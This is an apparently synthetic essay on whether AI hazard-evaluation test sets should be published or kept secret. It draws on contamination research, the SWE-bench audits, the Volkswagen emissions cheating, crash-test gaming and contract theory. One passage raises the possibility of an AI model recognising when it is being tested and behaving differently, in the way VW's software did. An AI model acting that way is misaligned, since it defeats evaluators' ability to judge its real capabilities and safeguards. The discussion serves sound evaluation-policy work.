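# Secret and published test sets in AI hazard assessment

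## The dilemma and the parts of a test standard

AI hazard assessment means testing AI systems for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a chemical weapon, and testing the safeguards against such use. AI developers, government institutes and private evaluators do this work. A test standard specifies which systems they test, how they test them, and what a given score means for a system's release. Whoever writes a standard has to decide how much of it to publish, and there is an argument for publishing more and an argument for publishing less.

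Nobody can audit, reproduce or contest a test standard they cannot read. If an agency announces that a model is safe to release and shows neither its questions nor its scoring, outsiders can only take its word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith without verifiable evidence. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that when test makers hide how they chose their questions, outsiders cannot tell a real gain in ability from a favourable selection. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that disclosure would not stop people from designing slanted tests, but would let academics, rival developers and civil society groups spot them and challenge claims based on them.

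The second argument is that a test stops measuring what it was meant to measure once it is published. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and published questions end up in that text. A model trained on a question and its answer can then answer correctly without working it out. People also adapt to criteria they can see. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes how parties being assessed, once they can see the decision rules, satisfy those rules rather than achieve the outcome the rules are meant to promote.

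Hazard tests carry a further risk because the questions themselves may help an attacker. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of how well models resist attempts to get round their safeguards, says that credible evaluation needs clear methods and scoring criteria, but that releasing exact prompts may make misuse easier and makes it harder to establish that nobody trained the tested models on them. Official guidance contains the same tension. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to inspect a test's questions by hand where possible, and a few lines later recommends keeping questions or answers private.

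### What the tests measure and what a score can set off

A capability test measures what a model can do. It consists of test items, each a question, prompt or task with its answer key or scoring rule. Some items are short questions, for example about laboratory work, and others are long tasks in which the model operates software by itself. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a common format for testing hacking skills, in which evaluators hide a string of text, the "flag", inside a target computer system and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. The institute also has experts probe models by hand, and runs studies that compare people using an AI system with people using ordinary tools such as internet search.

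In hazard assessment, a high score is bad on a capability test but good on a safeguard test, which measures whether a model refuses or avoids harmful behaviour.

One set of questions can test both a model's capability and its safeguards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, developed it with CAISSI, a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. They also usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

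A test score matters when a decision depends on it. The AI Security Institute has been working on "capability thresholds", abilities that indicate potentially severe risk and should trigger action to reduce it. It wants to settle in advance which test results count as crossing a threshold. It starts with quick automated tests. A worrying result leads to closer manual testing and, if the concern persists, full expert probing that can take several weeks. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability before release can add safeguards or decline to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, found the same logic in the safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had then adopted. Under these frameworks, developers would test often enough to catch a weaker, earlier form of an ability and put protections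 in place before the dangerous form arrived.

They doubt that the earlier form will reliably come first. They also point out that a capability test gives only a lower bound. A model that completes a task can certainly do it, and a model that answers 60% of a standard question set correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, unless it has seen the first batch and not the second. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task. In one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

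Developers test their own models. On the government side, the International Network brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Private evaluators include Scale AI, the industry consortium MLCommons, and METR, a research organisation that has tested Anthropic's models. As of early 2025, outside evaluators worked under voluntary agreements (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*), so a developer that disliked an evaluator's terms could refuse to take part.

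### Seven parts that can be public or secret

People often argue about whether "the test" should be secret, as if it were one object. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, separate a test's content (the questions, the answer keys and the rules for turning answers into a score) from its design (what the test is supposed to measure, and the evidence that it does). A standard with consequences attached needs a finer division, because its writers can publish or withhold each of these separately:

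- Who is covered. A rule has to pick out the models that must take the test. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the US government should withhold details that could help a cyberattacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a "covered model". (The White House has not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports.)
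- What is measured. "Knowledge of virology" and "ability to talk a beginner through a failed experiment" are different abilities, and a score of 40% means little to a reader who does not know which one it refers to.
- The method. This includes the prompts around each question, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and whether the evaluators have switched its safeguards off. The GPT-4 Turbo result shows how much hangs on it: without the method, an outsider cannot tell a weak model from a weak effort to draw out its abilities.
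- The items themselves.
- The answers. An evaluator can publish questions and keep the keys and marking guides back. The protection is partial, since a developer with its own experts can write the answers again.
- The pass mark, which on a capability test is really a ceiling: the score above which the developer must act.
- The results. These range from a one-word verdict to full transcripts of what the model did. NIST notes that transcripts help third parties find cheating, and that evaluators can release them for a representative subset of tasks and still keep the rest back. A government can also close this part while the tests go on. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* says that Congress began asking in August why CAISSI had suddenly stopped making its safety reports public.

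Secrecy also depends on the audience. The Regulatory Review distinguishes opening a system to regulators from opening it to the people it judges. An evaluator could likewise show every test item to an auditor and none to the developer.

The parts of a test standard need separate treatment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agency tests models with 200 questions on computer intrusion, and a model that answers 60% or more correctly cannot be released until its developer strengthens the safeguards. A new model answers 126 correctly, or 63%.

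In one version, the agency publishes the 60% limit and hides the questions. The developer knows the rule, which side of it the model fell on, and what it has to do next, but it cannot check the marking. If seven of the answers the agency counted as correct were wrong, the true total is 119, or 59.5%, and the model should have been cleared. The problem in this version is possible marking error, which a competent reviewer with access to the questions could find without publishing anything.

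In the other version, the agency publishes the questions and hides the limit. Anyone can run the test, get the score of 126, and dispute a faulty answer key, but the developer cannot tell whether 63% is too high. The agency could hold one company to 60% and its rival to 65%, or pick the limit after seeing the score, and no expert in computer intrusion could detect this by studying the questions. This version lacks a fixed rule that applies equally to everyone. A sealed record of the limit, made before the test, would help with that.

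There is also less reason to hide the limit than the questions, because a model can learn answers by training on the questions but can learn nothing about intrusion from the number 60. The number does give developers a target, and Truong and colleagues would hide scoring thresholds along with questions and labels. But their argument is based largely on leaderboards, where companies compete for rank and tune their models to any scoring formula they can see. It applies less well to a limit that determines whether a company may release its product.

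### Contamination and the developer's interface

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, as when a developer gathers web pages that include a published test, or deliberately, when a developer trains on the test to change the score. Both can produce score inflation, the part of a score that comes from exposure to the items and would disappear on equivalent items the model had never seen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this inflation grew with the amount of contamination and the size of the model.

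Whether a developer trained on a test deliberately or by accident matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Penalties and contracts may deter deliberate training, but they do little to stop someone from accidentally saving a test file in the wrong folder. Trask and colleagues warn that trust, contracts and promises not to keep records may not be enough to protect against accidents. They also cite a 2024 analysis that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

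Contamination of training data is different from what Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISSI under its earlier name, CAISI, call "solution contamination". In solution contamination, a model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the internet for a published walkthrough. Evaluators can prevent much of this by cutting off internet access, but that doesn't help with contaminated training data, because the model was trained on it before the test began.

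The standard defence is a held-out set of test items, which evaluators keep from developers and the public so that no model can train on them. NIST (2026), for instance, has begun a general testing programme that runs volunteers' models on "blind data" in a sealed-off environment. The programme is not a hazard test, but it shows the simplest form of the arrangement, in which evaluators run the model where the data is kept.

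Testing most commercial models requires sending the test questions to the developer. A developer that sells access to a proprietary model keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, on servers it controls. An outside evaluator reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one computer program sends requests to another. The evaluator's program sends the full text of each question, and the developer's server must process that text to produce a reply, so the developer can store both. Running a 600-question test this way gives the developer all 600 questions. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the developer's own experts could work out the answers, as they could for any published question.

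Truong and colleagues contrast this with exams for people. Someone who sits a school entrance exam also sees every question but remembers only a few, and those imperfectly, while a server can store them all word for word.

Evaluators usually rely on a promise that the developer will not store their test questions. The AI Security Institute lists "non-logging guarantees" as one way to protect its tests, and some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether developers apply such terms to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify compliance. Some test makers have planned for this uncertainty. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, maintain a "semi-private" set for models that they can reach only through a company's API. They tested OpenAI's o3 model on that set and did not expose their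 fully held-out puzzles to it.

Models with published weights avoid the problem, since an evaluator can download one and run it on its own machines. To do the same with a proprietary model, the evaluator would need a copy of the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to keep a test secret. Those weights are very expensive to produce and could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

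Bucknall and colleagues state the deadlock formally. Let P_M be the information the model owner wants to keep private and P_E the information the evaluator wants to keep private. Let R_M and R_E be what each requires from the other. A privacy problem exists if P_E overlaps with R_M or P_M overlaps with R_E, and it is mutual if both pairs overlap. The evaluator's test items belong in P_E. The owner has no direct need to read them, but they can also fall within R_M, because the owner may insist on watching the queries to check that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds. Details of the model's construction belong in P_M, and a thorough evaluator often wants those too. An ordinary API favours the owner. After such a test, the items may still be secret from the public, but they are no longer reliably secret from the company that would gain most from knowing them.

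### The three positions

Advocates of full publication would release every item and scoring procedure, and continually add new material to deal with contamination. Advocates of secrecy would tightly control items and scoring rules, because they think a test that models can memorise is worth little however open it is. Advocates of a split, including Truong and colleagues, would publish a test's design and the evidence that it measures what its makers claim, but hide the items.

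## The case for publishing the tests

Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a family of public leaderboards and the software that produces them, is an example of near-complete publication. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 kinds of task for the first edition, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), and released every prompt, every model response and the code. A reader who doubts a score can look up the question, read the model's response and see how the software marked it. Most of HELM covers general ability rather than hazards, but the same argument for openness applies to hazard tests.

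Advocates of publication point to the need for outside checks. According to Truong, Wang and colleagues, advocates also argue that hidden parts of a test favour whoever has privileged access to them, and that openness lets more people take part.

### Finding faulty items

Test makers write ambiguous questions, put wrong answers in the key, and build automatic markers that reject correct answers. HELM's published records let other researchers look for such faults. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, using records of which questions dozens of models got right or wrong on nine tests. They also work at Stanford, but none of them helped write the original HELM paper.

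The researchers assumed that an average score sums up a single underlying ability, as people do whenever they quote one. This assumption leads to a standard formula from educational testing, in which AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability σ(θᵢ − zⱼ). Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If the assumption holds, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too, so a question that strong models miss and weak models answer correctly is suspicious. The researchers gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each test. On the test where the method did best, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50.

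The marking software for a set of school maths problems accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". AIR-Bench, a safety test, contained a prompt in heavy slang that asked for a stereotyped character described as a "South Asian bird". Models that took "bird" to mean an animal scored better than models that understood it to mean a woman, so the test counted misunderstanding the prompt as good behaviour.

HELM's own team also corrects its work in public. In June 2026, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry added a notice to *HELM Arabic* (2025) saying that a bug had left out the passages some questions referred to. The notice links to the code changes, so readers can check the repair too.

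### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI has supplied the most detailed recent evidence, from two public coding tests. In one, SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a fault in a real software project and has to fix the code. Automated checks then test whether the fix works. OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It assembled the test's 500 tasks in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

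In February 2026, OpenAI went back to 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required details that the task description never mentioned. One set of checks looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features beyond those described. One task described a single bug, but its checks covered three that the original programmers had fixed together.

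OpenAI chose tasks its model struggled with, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole set. But it still amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that test in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while engineers, working five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

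Many of these faults would be dangerous in a hazard test. A check that rejects working solutions makes a model look less capable than it is. If the task were to break into a server, the evaluator could record a successful attack as a failure and clear the model for release. The audits also found checks so loose that incomplete work passed, which would produce false alarms in a hazard test.

Outsiders could not have found the same faults in a hidden set from the scores alone. OpenAI's reviewers read the task descriptions, the checks and the reference solutions, and could consult the models' attempts. The software agents could also run the checks.

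A custodian, the body that keeps a private test set, could take a middle course by numbering the questions and publishing a grid of which ones each model got right, while keeping the text private. The first stage of Truong, Tu and colleagues' method needs only this grid, so outsiders could use it to flag question 117, for example, as suspicious, though someone with access would still have to read the question. The method also needs results from many models, and Truong, Tu and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. DualChem's developers tested about 30, and a test that only a few leading models have taken would produce a grid too small to be much use.

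The custodian could also hire engineers under a confidentiality agreement, and they would probably have noticed the `get_annotation` problem. Publication did not expose the faults quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public and in wide use for about 18 months before OpenAI reported them, and finding them took a great deal of paid expert time. OpenAI concluded from the February audit that the field needs more privately written tests.

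Still, anyone can check a published test for errors without the custodian's permission. This matters more for hazard tests than for coding tests. OpenAI had a commercial reason to examine coding tasks its model kept failing, but a developer has little reason to complain when its model wrongly fails a hazard test. Finding the errors is then left to people the custodian may not have thought to invite.

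### Reruns, access and trust

Small differences in method can change a score a great deal. Liang and colleagues found that one model's accuracy on the same task ranged from roughly 30% to 80% depending on how they set up the prompt. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complained that developers often reported scores that nobody could properly compare on MMLU, a popular general-knowledge quiz. In response, they published all the raw prompts and answers. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025), in *HELM Capabilities*, collected four published scores for one Qwen model on a harder version of the quiz: 51%, 55%, 58% and 72%. Publishing the method and the items lets readers work out why such figures differ. Anyone can rerun a HELM leaderboard by following *Reproducing Leaderboards*, a guide from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that built HELM.

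Hazard tests are harder to rerun, even when every item is public. Evaluators often want to test a model with its safeguards switched off, to see what it could do for someone who had bypassed them. An outsider with an ordinary account gets the version that refuses hazardous requests. So outsiders can fully repeat a capability test on models with published weights, but for proprietary models they would need the developer's cooperation as well as the questions.

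Advocates of publication also want small developers and university researchers to have the same access as large companies. Access can become unequal, as it did on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented undisclosed private testing there and large differences in how much data proprietary and open-source developers received. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 and published only the strongest result. Secret hazard tests could produce a similar imbalance, because a company that has already taken the test through its own API may have kept the questions, while a newcomer has seen none. Publication removes that advantage, but large companies can still afford more testing. HELM's first round, which covered 30 models, used about 19,500 hours of GPU time and cost $38,001 in fees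 to model providers, although testing a single model would cost far less.

If anyone can repeat a test, readers don't have to rely on the honesty of the organisation that ran it. They still have to trust the test makers' choice of what to measure, but they can see that choice and argue with it. HELM publishes its test items, except for some in its medical version that it withholds to protect patients' privacy.

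Finally, a public test gives researchers a common target. Truong, Wang and colleagues credit public tests with coordinating progress across the field, and note that models mastered GLUE, an early test of language understanding, within a year of its launch. This is a real advantage for safeguard tests, because a small group with a new way of resisting attacks can show that it works by measuring it on the same prompts a large company uses. The argument is much weaker for capability tests, because researchers competing on a hacking leaderboard would be building models that are better at hacking. A public capability test would still help researchers who are trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and need to show that its score has fallen.

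### Assumptions open to challenge

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its items are flawless. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators get from a test to a claim of safety. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to do them. They act if it succeeds and infer that it is probably safe if it fails.

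That inference needs at least three assumptions. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant routes to harm. They must have drawn out the model's full ability. And failure at the substitute task must imply failure at the dangerous one, so there must be no way to do the dangerous task without the skill the substitute measures. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which might cause harm by routes no human would try.

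They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to have outside experts review the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop. If an agency hides its reasoning, critics can't point out a route to harm that the agency missed.

This supports publishing the reasoning behind a test more than publishing every question. Barnett and Thiergart don't ask for the questions, and they would withhold assumptions that could alert attackers to new methods. An advocate of full publication can reply that it is hard to judge a substitute task without seeing it. That seems to justify publishing a few worked examples, but it is less clear why a critic would need all 200 questions to see that a written quiz does not test laboratory skill.

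### The answer to contamination

Advocates of publication accept that developers may train on public items. In the first edition of HELM, Liang and colleagues said they had a limited understanding of how contaminated the models were. One answer is to keep adding new items. The HELM team planned a "living benchmark" with regular additions, and for the 2025 leaderboard they favoured recent tests that leading models had not yet mastered.

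But a new batch of items is reliably uncontaminated only for models that finished training before its release, so someone has to keep writing items, checking them and paying for the work. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have looked after HELM since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards receive no new evaluations. New items also bring new mistakes, as OpenAI found when it moved to SWE-bench Pro. A government agency with a permanent budget could do better at both upkeep and checking, so the objection is more about resources than principle.

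The other answer is to make the tasks so close to the real hazard that training for the test teaches the model the capability. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe testing as a game in which the test maker moves first and the developer then puts effort into changing its model to get a better result. That change may game the test or improve the model. If learning the skill is the easiest way to raise the score, a high score after training still reflects the model's ability.

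A multiple-choice biology quiz does not meet this condition. Suppose an agency publishes 200 questions with four options each. A developer can easily train a model until it gets all 200 right, and the model may do no better than before on 200 new questions. Shuffling the options would stop the model from memorising letters, but it could still memorise the text of the answers. Even a model that had learned all the biology in the quiz might be unable to guide a beginner through a failed experiment.

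Realistic tasks can fail in the same way if each has one fixed answer. The SWE-bench tasks are real software repairs, but OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory.

A full simulated network intrusion with varied targets is a much stronger test. The model has to break into a network of machines built by the evaluators, move between machines and reach a protected file. The layout, software, passwords and weaknesses change on every run, so memorising an earlier route does not help. A model that has trained on thousands of these networks until it can break into new ones has learned a good deal about network intrusion.

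How much a model learns from a published simulation depends on how varied the simulation is. Suppose the software combines 20 ways into a network, 15 ways of moving between machines and 10 ways of reaching the protected file. That makes 3,000 different networks, but a model needs to learn only 45 techniques to beat them all. It could then fail against a real company whose weakness is not among those 45. It could also learn quirks of the simulator, such as where the protected file usually sits. Evaluators can reduce both problems by adding techniques and testing on systems built by other people.

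A more serious problem arises when the argument holds. If training on the simulation does teach a model to break into networks, then publishing the simulation lets anyone who can train a model give it that skill. The scores would be accurate, but the test would have helped create the danger it was meant to detect. Safeguard tests have less of this problem, because training a model against a wide and changing range of attacks makes it better at resisting them.

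## The case for keeping the tests secret

Advocates of secrecy think publication spoils any hazard test, because models can memorise an unrealistic one and attackers can train their own models on a realistic one. Truong and colleagues describe these advocates as caring more about whether a score is accurate than whether outsiders can reproduce it.

Supporters of secret tests argue that developers game the tests they know, that an attacker can learn from test questions about hazards, and that a government may not want to reveal which abilities it is looking for.

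### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known case of gaming a published test comes from the car industry. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to test Volkswagen's diesel cars only on dynamometers, treadmill-like machines that let a car run in place. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) describes how software in the engine computer used the speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and other signs to detect when a car was on a dynamometer. The software then switched on the full pollution controls, and turned them off when the car was back on the road. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Volkswagen Violations*.

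Volkswagen's scheme began with the 2009 model year and involved about 500,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on real roads. Regulators confronted Volkswagen with the findings in May 2014, but the company did not admit the scheme until September 2015, after the EPA and California had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

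The EPA then added tests that it would not describe. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers to expect driving cycles beyond the standard ones, under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use. Chris Grundler, who ran the agency's transport and air quality office, said, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). Two weeks later, he told Congress that the agency was "going to be unpredictable" (The Washington Times, 2015).

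Under the new programme, the EPA tested every 2015 and 2016 light-duty diesel model on sale in the country. This led directly to its allegations about further Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche vehicles, according to EHS Today's *Porsche, Audi Added to List of Volkswagen Cars With Defeat Devices*. The testing also led to a case against Fiat Chrysler, in which the EPA alleged that about 100,000 vehicles controlled pollution less well in some normal driving than on the federal tests. PBS reported that the testing had identified eight software functions, and that the company denied wrongdoing. The EPA later settled the case.

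It is hard to tell how much of this success came from secrecy. The West Virginia researchers tested on the road, which required no secret method because Volkswagen had built its software to recognise a laboratory. Secrecy matters more against future cheating, because a manufacturer that knew the new cycles could program its cars to recognise them too. The EPA also kept its standard test cycles, and an honest manufacturer did not need to know the extra ones, since a car whose pollution controls work in all normal driving will pass whichever cycle the agency picks.

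The Volkswagen case also shows a limit of hiding test items. The company's software responded to the conditions of the test, and an AI model that could similarly recognise a test might behave differently even on questions it had never seen. Evaluators would have to make the test look like ordinary use as well as keep the questions secret.

### Crash tests on one side of the car

Manufacturers can also fit a product to a known test without cheating. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates cars by crashing them, introduced a "small overlap" test in 2012. In this test, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with 25% of its width, as it might hit a tree or a pole. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good".

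IIHS later crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one would have rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. Two other models looked symmetrical but did much worse on the passenger's side, so inspection alone would not have revealed the problem.

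Some of the gap has innocent causes. IIHS thought normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in two of the cars, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals may strengthen the driver's side anyway. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first. But a further check suggests the test was the main cause. IIHS ran an older test, with 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other car, and both did well. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, but other organisations already ran the older one in countries where the driver sits on the right, so companies selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides for it.

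In 2017, IIHS responded with a second known test, for the passenger's side, rather than a secret one. FenderBender (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a new round the following April. Known tests can improve products a great deal. When IIHS introduced its original side-impact test in 2003, about one model in five rated good. By the time it introduced a tougher version, all 20 small SUVs it tested had good ratings on the old one, and the institute credits that progress with saving lives. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that the same 20 varied widely on the tougher test.

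Adding another known test is a good remedy when the testers can list what they have left out, as with a car's two front corners. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways someone could misuse an AI model, and even an agency that could write one might not be able to afford to test everything on it.

### Why uncertainty can spread effort

Jeremy Bentham made the theoretical case for hidden tests in 1830. He argued that if civil service candidates cannot know which part of a subject the examiners will choose, they have to study all of it. Truong and colleagues review modern versions of this idea from two fields.

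In strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, one party sets a rule f that turns a set of features x into a reward, and the other party changes x to get a better reward. Truong and colleagues treat f as the test and x as the model that a developer adjusts. They review a result by Braverman and Garg (2020), who showed that the rule must include some randomness to be as efficient as possible, where efficiency means the accuracy of the classification minus the cost of changing the features. A hidden test that draws new questions each time has this randomness, since the same model could score differently on two attempts, but the randomness disappears if the developer knows the questions.

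The other field is contract theory, the economics of rewarding people whose effort the payer cannot observe. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model an employer and a worker who puts effort e₁ into task 1 and e₂ into task 2. The worker finds one task easier and knows which it is, but the employer does not. If task 1 is the easy one, the effort costs the worker ½(e₁ + λe₂)², where λ is greater than 1, so each unit of effort on task 2 counts λ times as much as a unit on task 1. The employer wants the effort balanced across the tasks and gets a benefit of (δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort)/(δ + 1). The higher δ is, the more the neglected task matters.

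An employer could announce a fixed rate of pay for measured performance on each task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of such contracts, even when workers can choose between them, can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. To get workers to do the task they find harder, the employer has to pay more for it. But a worker who finds that task easy will choose the same contract and do only that task at the higher rate.

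Their alternative is for the employer to announce two pay formulas, one favouring task 1 and the other task 2, and pick between them at random after the worker has done the work. A worker who dislikes risk will put effort into both tasks, because neglecting one would mean low pay if the formula favouring it were picked. The more unequal the rates in each formula, the stronger this incentive becomes.

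### A developer with 100 days to spend

A simplified version shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose a developer has 100 days to train a model to refuse dangerous requests about hacking and chemistry. Each day spent on hacking raises the model's score on a hacking safeguard test by 1 point. Chemistry is harder for this developer, so each day spent on it raises the chemistry score by only 0.8 points. Both scores start at zero, and the agency has time to test only one area.

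If the agency announces that it will test hacking, the developer spends all 100 days on hacking safeguards. The model scores 100 on the test, but its chemistry safeguards remain at zero.

Suppose the agency will toss a coin after the developer submits the model. This uncertainty alone does not change the choice of a developer that wants the highest average score. It still spends all its days on hacking, which earns 100 points half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 50. Splitting the days evenly averages only 45.

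A developer that cares only about its worst possible score instead spends about 44 days on hacking and 56 on chemistry, which guarantees about 44 points whichever way the coin falls. Its average score drops by nearly 6 points, but it no longer risks a zero, and the public gets a model with some protection in both areas.

The agency could get the same spread without secrecy if it had time to test both areas. It could announce that a model needs 40 points in each, and the developer would then need 40 days for hacking and 50 for chemistry. Ederer and colleagues consider only pay that rises in a straight line with performance, but they acknowledge more generally that a sufficiently elaborate published contract would do as well as the coin toss at lower cost. They justify leaving out such contracts by arguing that they are hard to write and understand. However, a minimum score in every area is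 easy to understand, and release rules often take that form.

This argument for secrecy is strongest when an agency can test only a sample. Suppose there are 50 areas of concern and time to test five. If the agency announces the five, the developer knows which 45 it can neglect. The agency could still publish the full list of 50 and the odds of each being chosen. The worker in the model likewise knows both formulas and the odds of each, but not the outcome of the toss.

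### When secrecy loses its advantage

Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract beats any opaque one in each of three situations.

- The worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier. An agency that knew chemistry was this developer's weak point could simply give chemistry more weight.
- The worker is not sufficiently averse to risk, like the developer that kept all its days on hacking. A company that would lose months of sales after a failed test has reason to be cautious, but one that is racing a rival may prefer to gamble.
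- The employer does not value balance enough. This is the least likely to apply to hazard tests, since an attacker can go straight to the area where a model's safeguards are weakest.

Even where secrecy helps, it exposes people to risk, and they want compensation for that. In the model, the employer pays higher wages. An AI developer might demand something else in return, or refuse a voluntary test. Ederer and colleagues find that the coin toss compares best with published pay when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, the worker is very averse to risk, and performance is measured with little error. A small or badly marked test produces noisier scores, so an agency has less to gain from hiding it.

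Secrecy can also mislead the developers it is meant to motivate. Truong and colleagues cite Ghalme and colleagues (2021), who calculate a "price of opacity" and show that hiding a rule can make its results less accurate, particularly when the rule-setter does not know what the other side thinks the rule is. If a developer wrongly assumes that an agency tests only hacking, it will neglect chemistry just as it would if the agency had announced a hacking-only test. Secrecy is also less useful when developers respond to a known test by making real improvements, as carmakers did with the side-impact test.

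### The objection that secrets leak

Critics reply that secrecy only delays gaming. Braverman and Garg themselves consider keeping a rule secret impractical, because some information will leak over time. Developers could also infer a fixed test's contents from its results. Bechavod and colleagues (2022), whose paper Truong and colleagues also review, study groups that pool what they learn about a hidden rule. They find that groups with different information have unequal chances to improve. A small AI company with no one to share information with would be at a disadvantage.

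Advocates of secrecy can accept that every fixed test eventually leaks. A test has to stay secret only until the model has taken it, because a later leak cannot change the result. The agency then needs new questions for the next model. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend rotating hidden sets, generating new items and limiting how often each one is used. Grundler's promise to be unpredictable likewise committed the EPA to changing its methods. How often an agency has to replace its items depends on how fast they leak, and a single run may be enough to leak them if the model is tested through its developer's own servers.

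Choosing the test late removes part of the problem. If the agency tosses its coin after the developer has submitted the finished model, there is no outcome to leak before then.

### Items that instruct

Rotating test questions does not make a leaked question safe if it teaches someone how to cause harm. Unlike an ordinary exam question, which is harmless once retired, a question about a weapon may still be as useful to an attacker as it was on the day of the test.

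Answer keys are often more dangerous than questions. To test whether a model could help a beginner fix a failed experiment, an evaluator has to describe a procedure that almost works and write down how to correct it. A few hundred such items would amount to an expert-checked troubleshooting manual.

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Its makers describe this skill as dual-use, meaning that it helps legitimate research but could also help someone misuse a virus. They have restricted access to the questions instead of publishing the full set.

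The most informative test items depend on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and evaluators have the most reason to keep those items secret. Much hazardous knowledge is already in textbooks, and publishing an item whose answer anyone can look up adds little danger. But such an item is also a poor test of whether a model gives an attacker extra help, since the attacker could have looked up the answer too.

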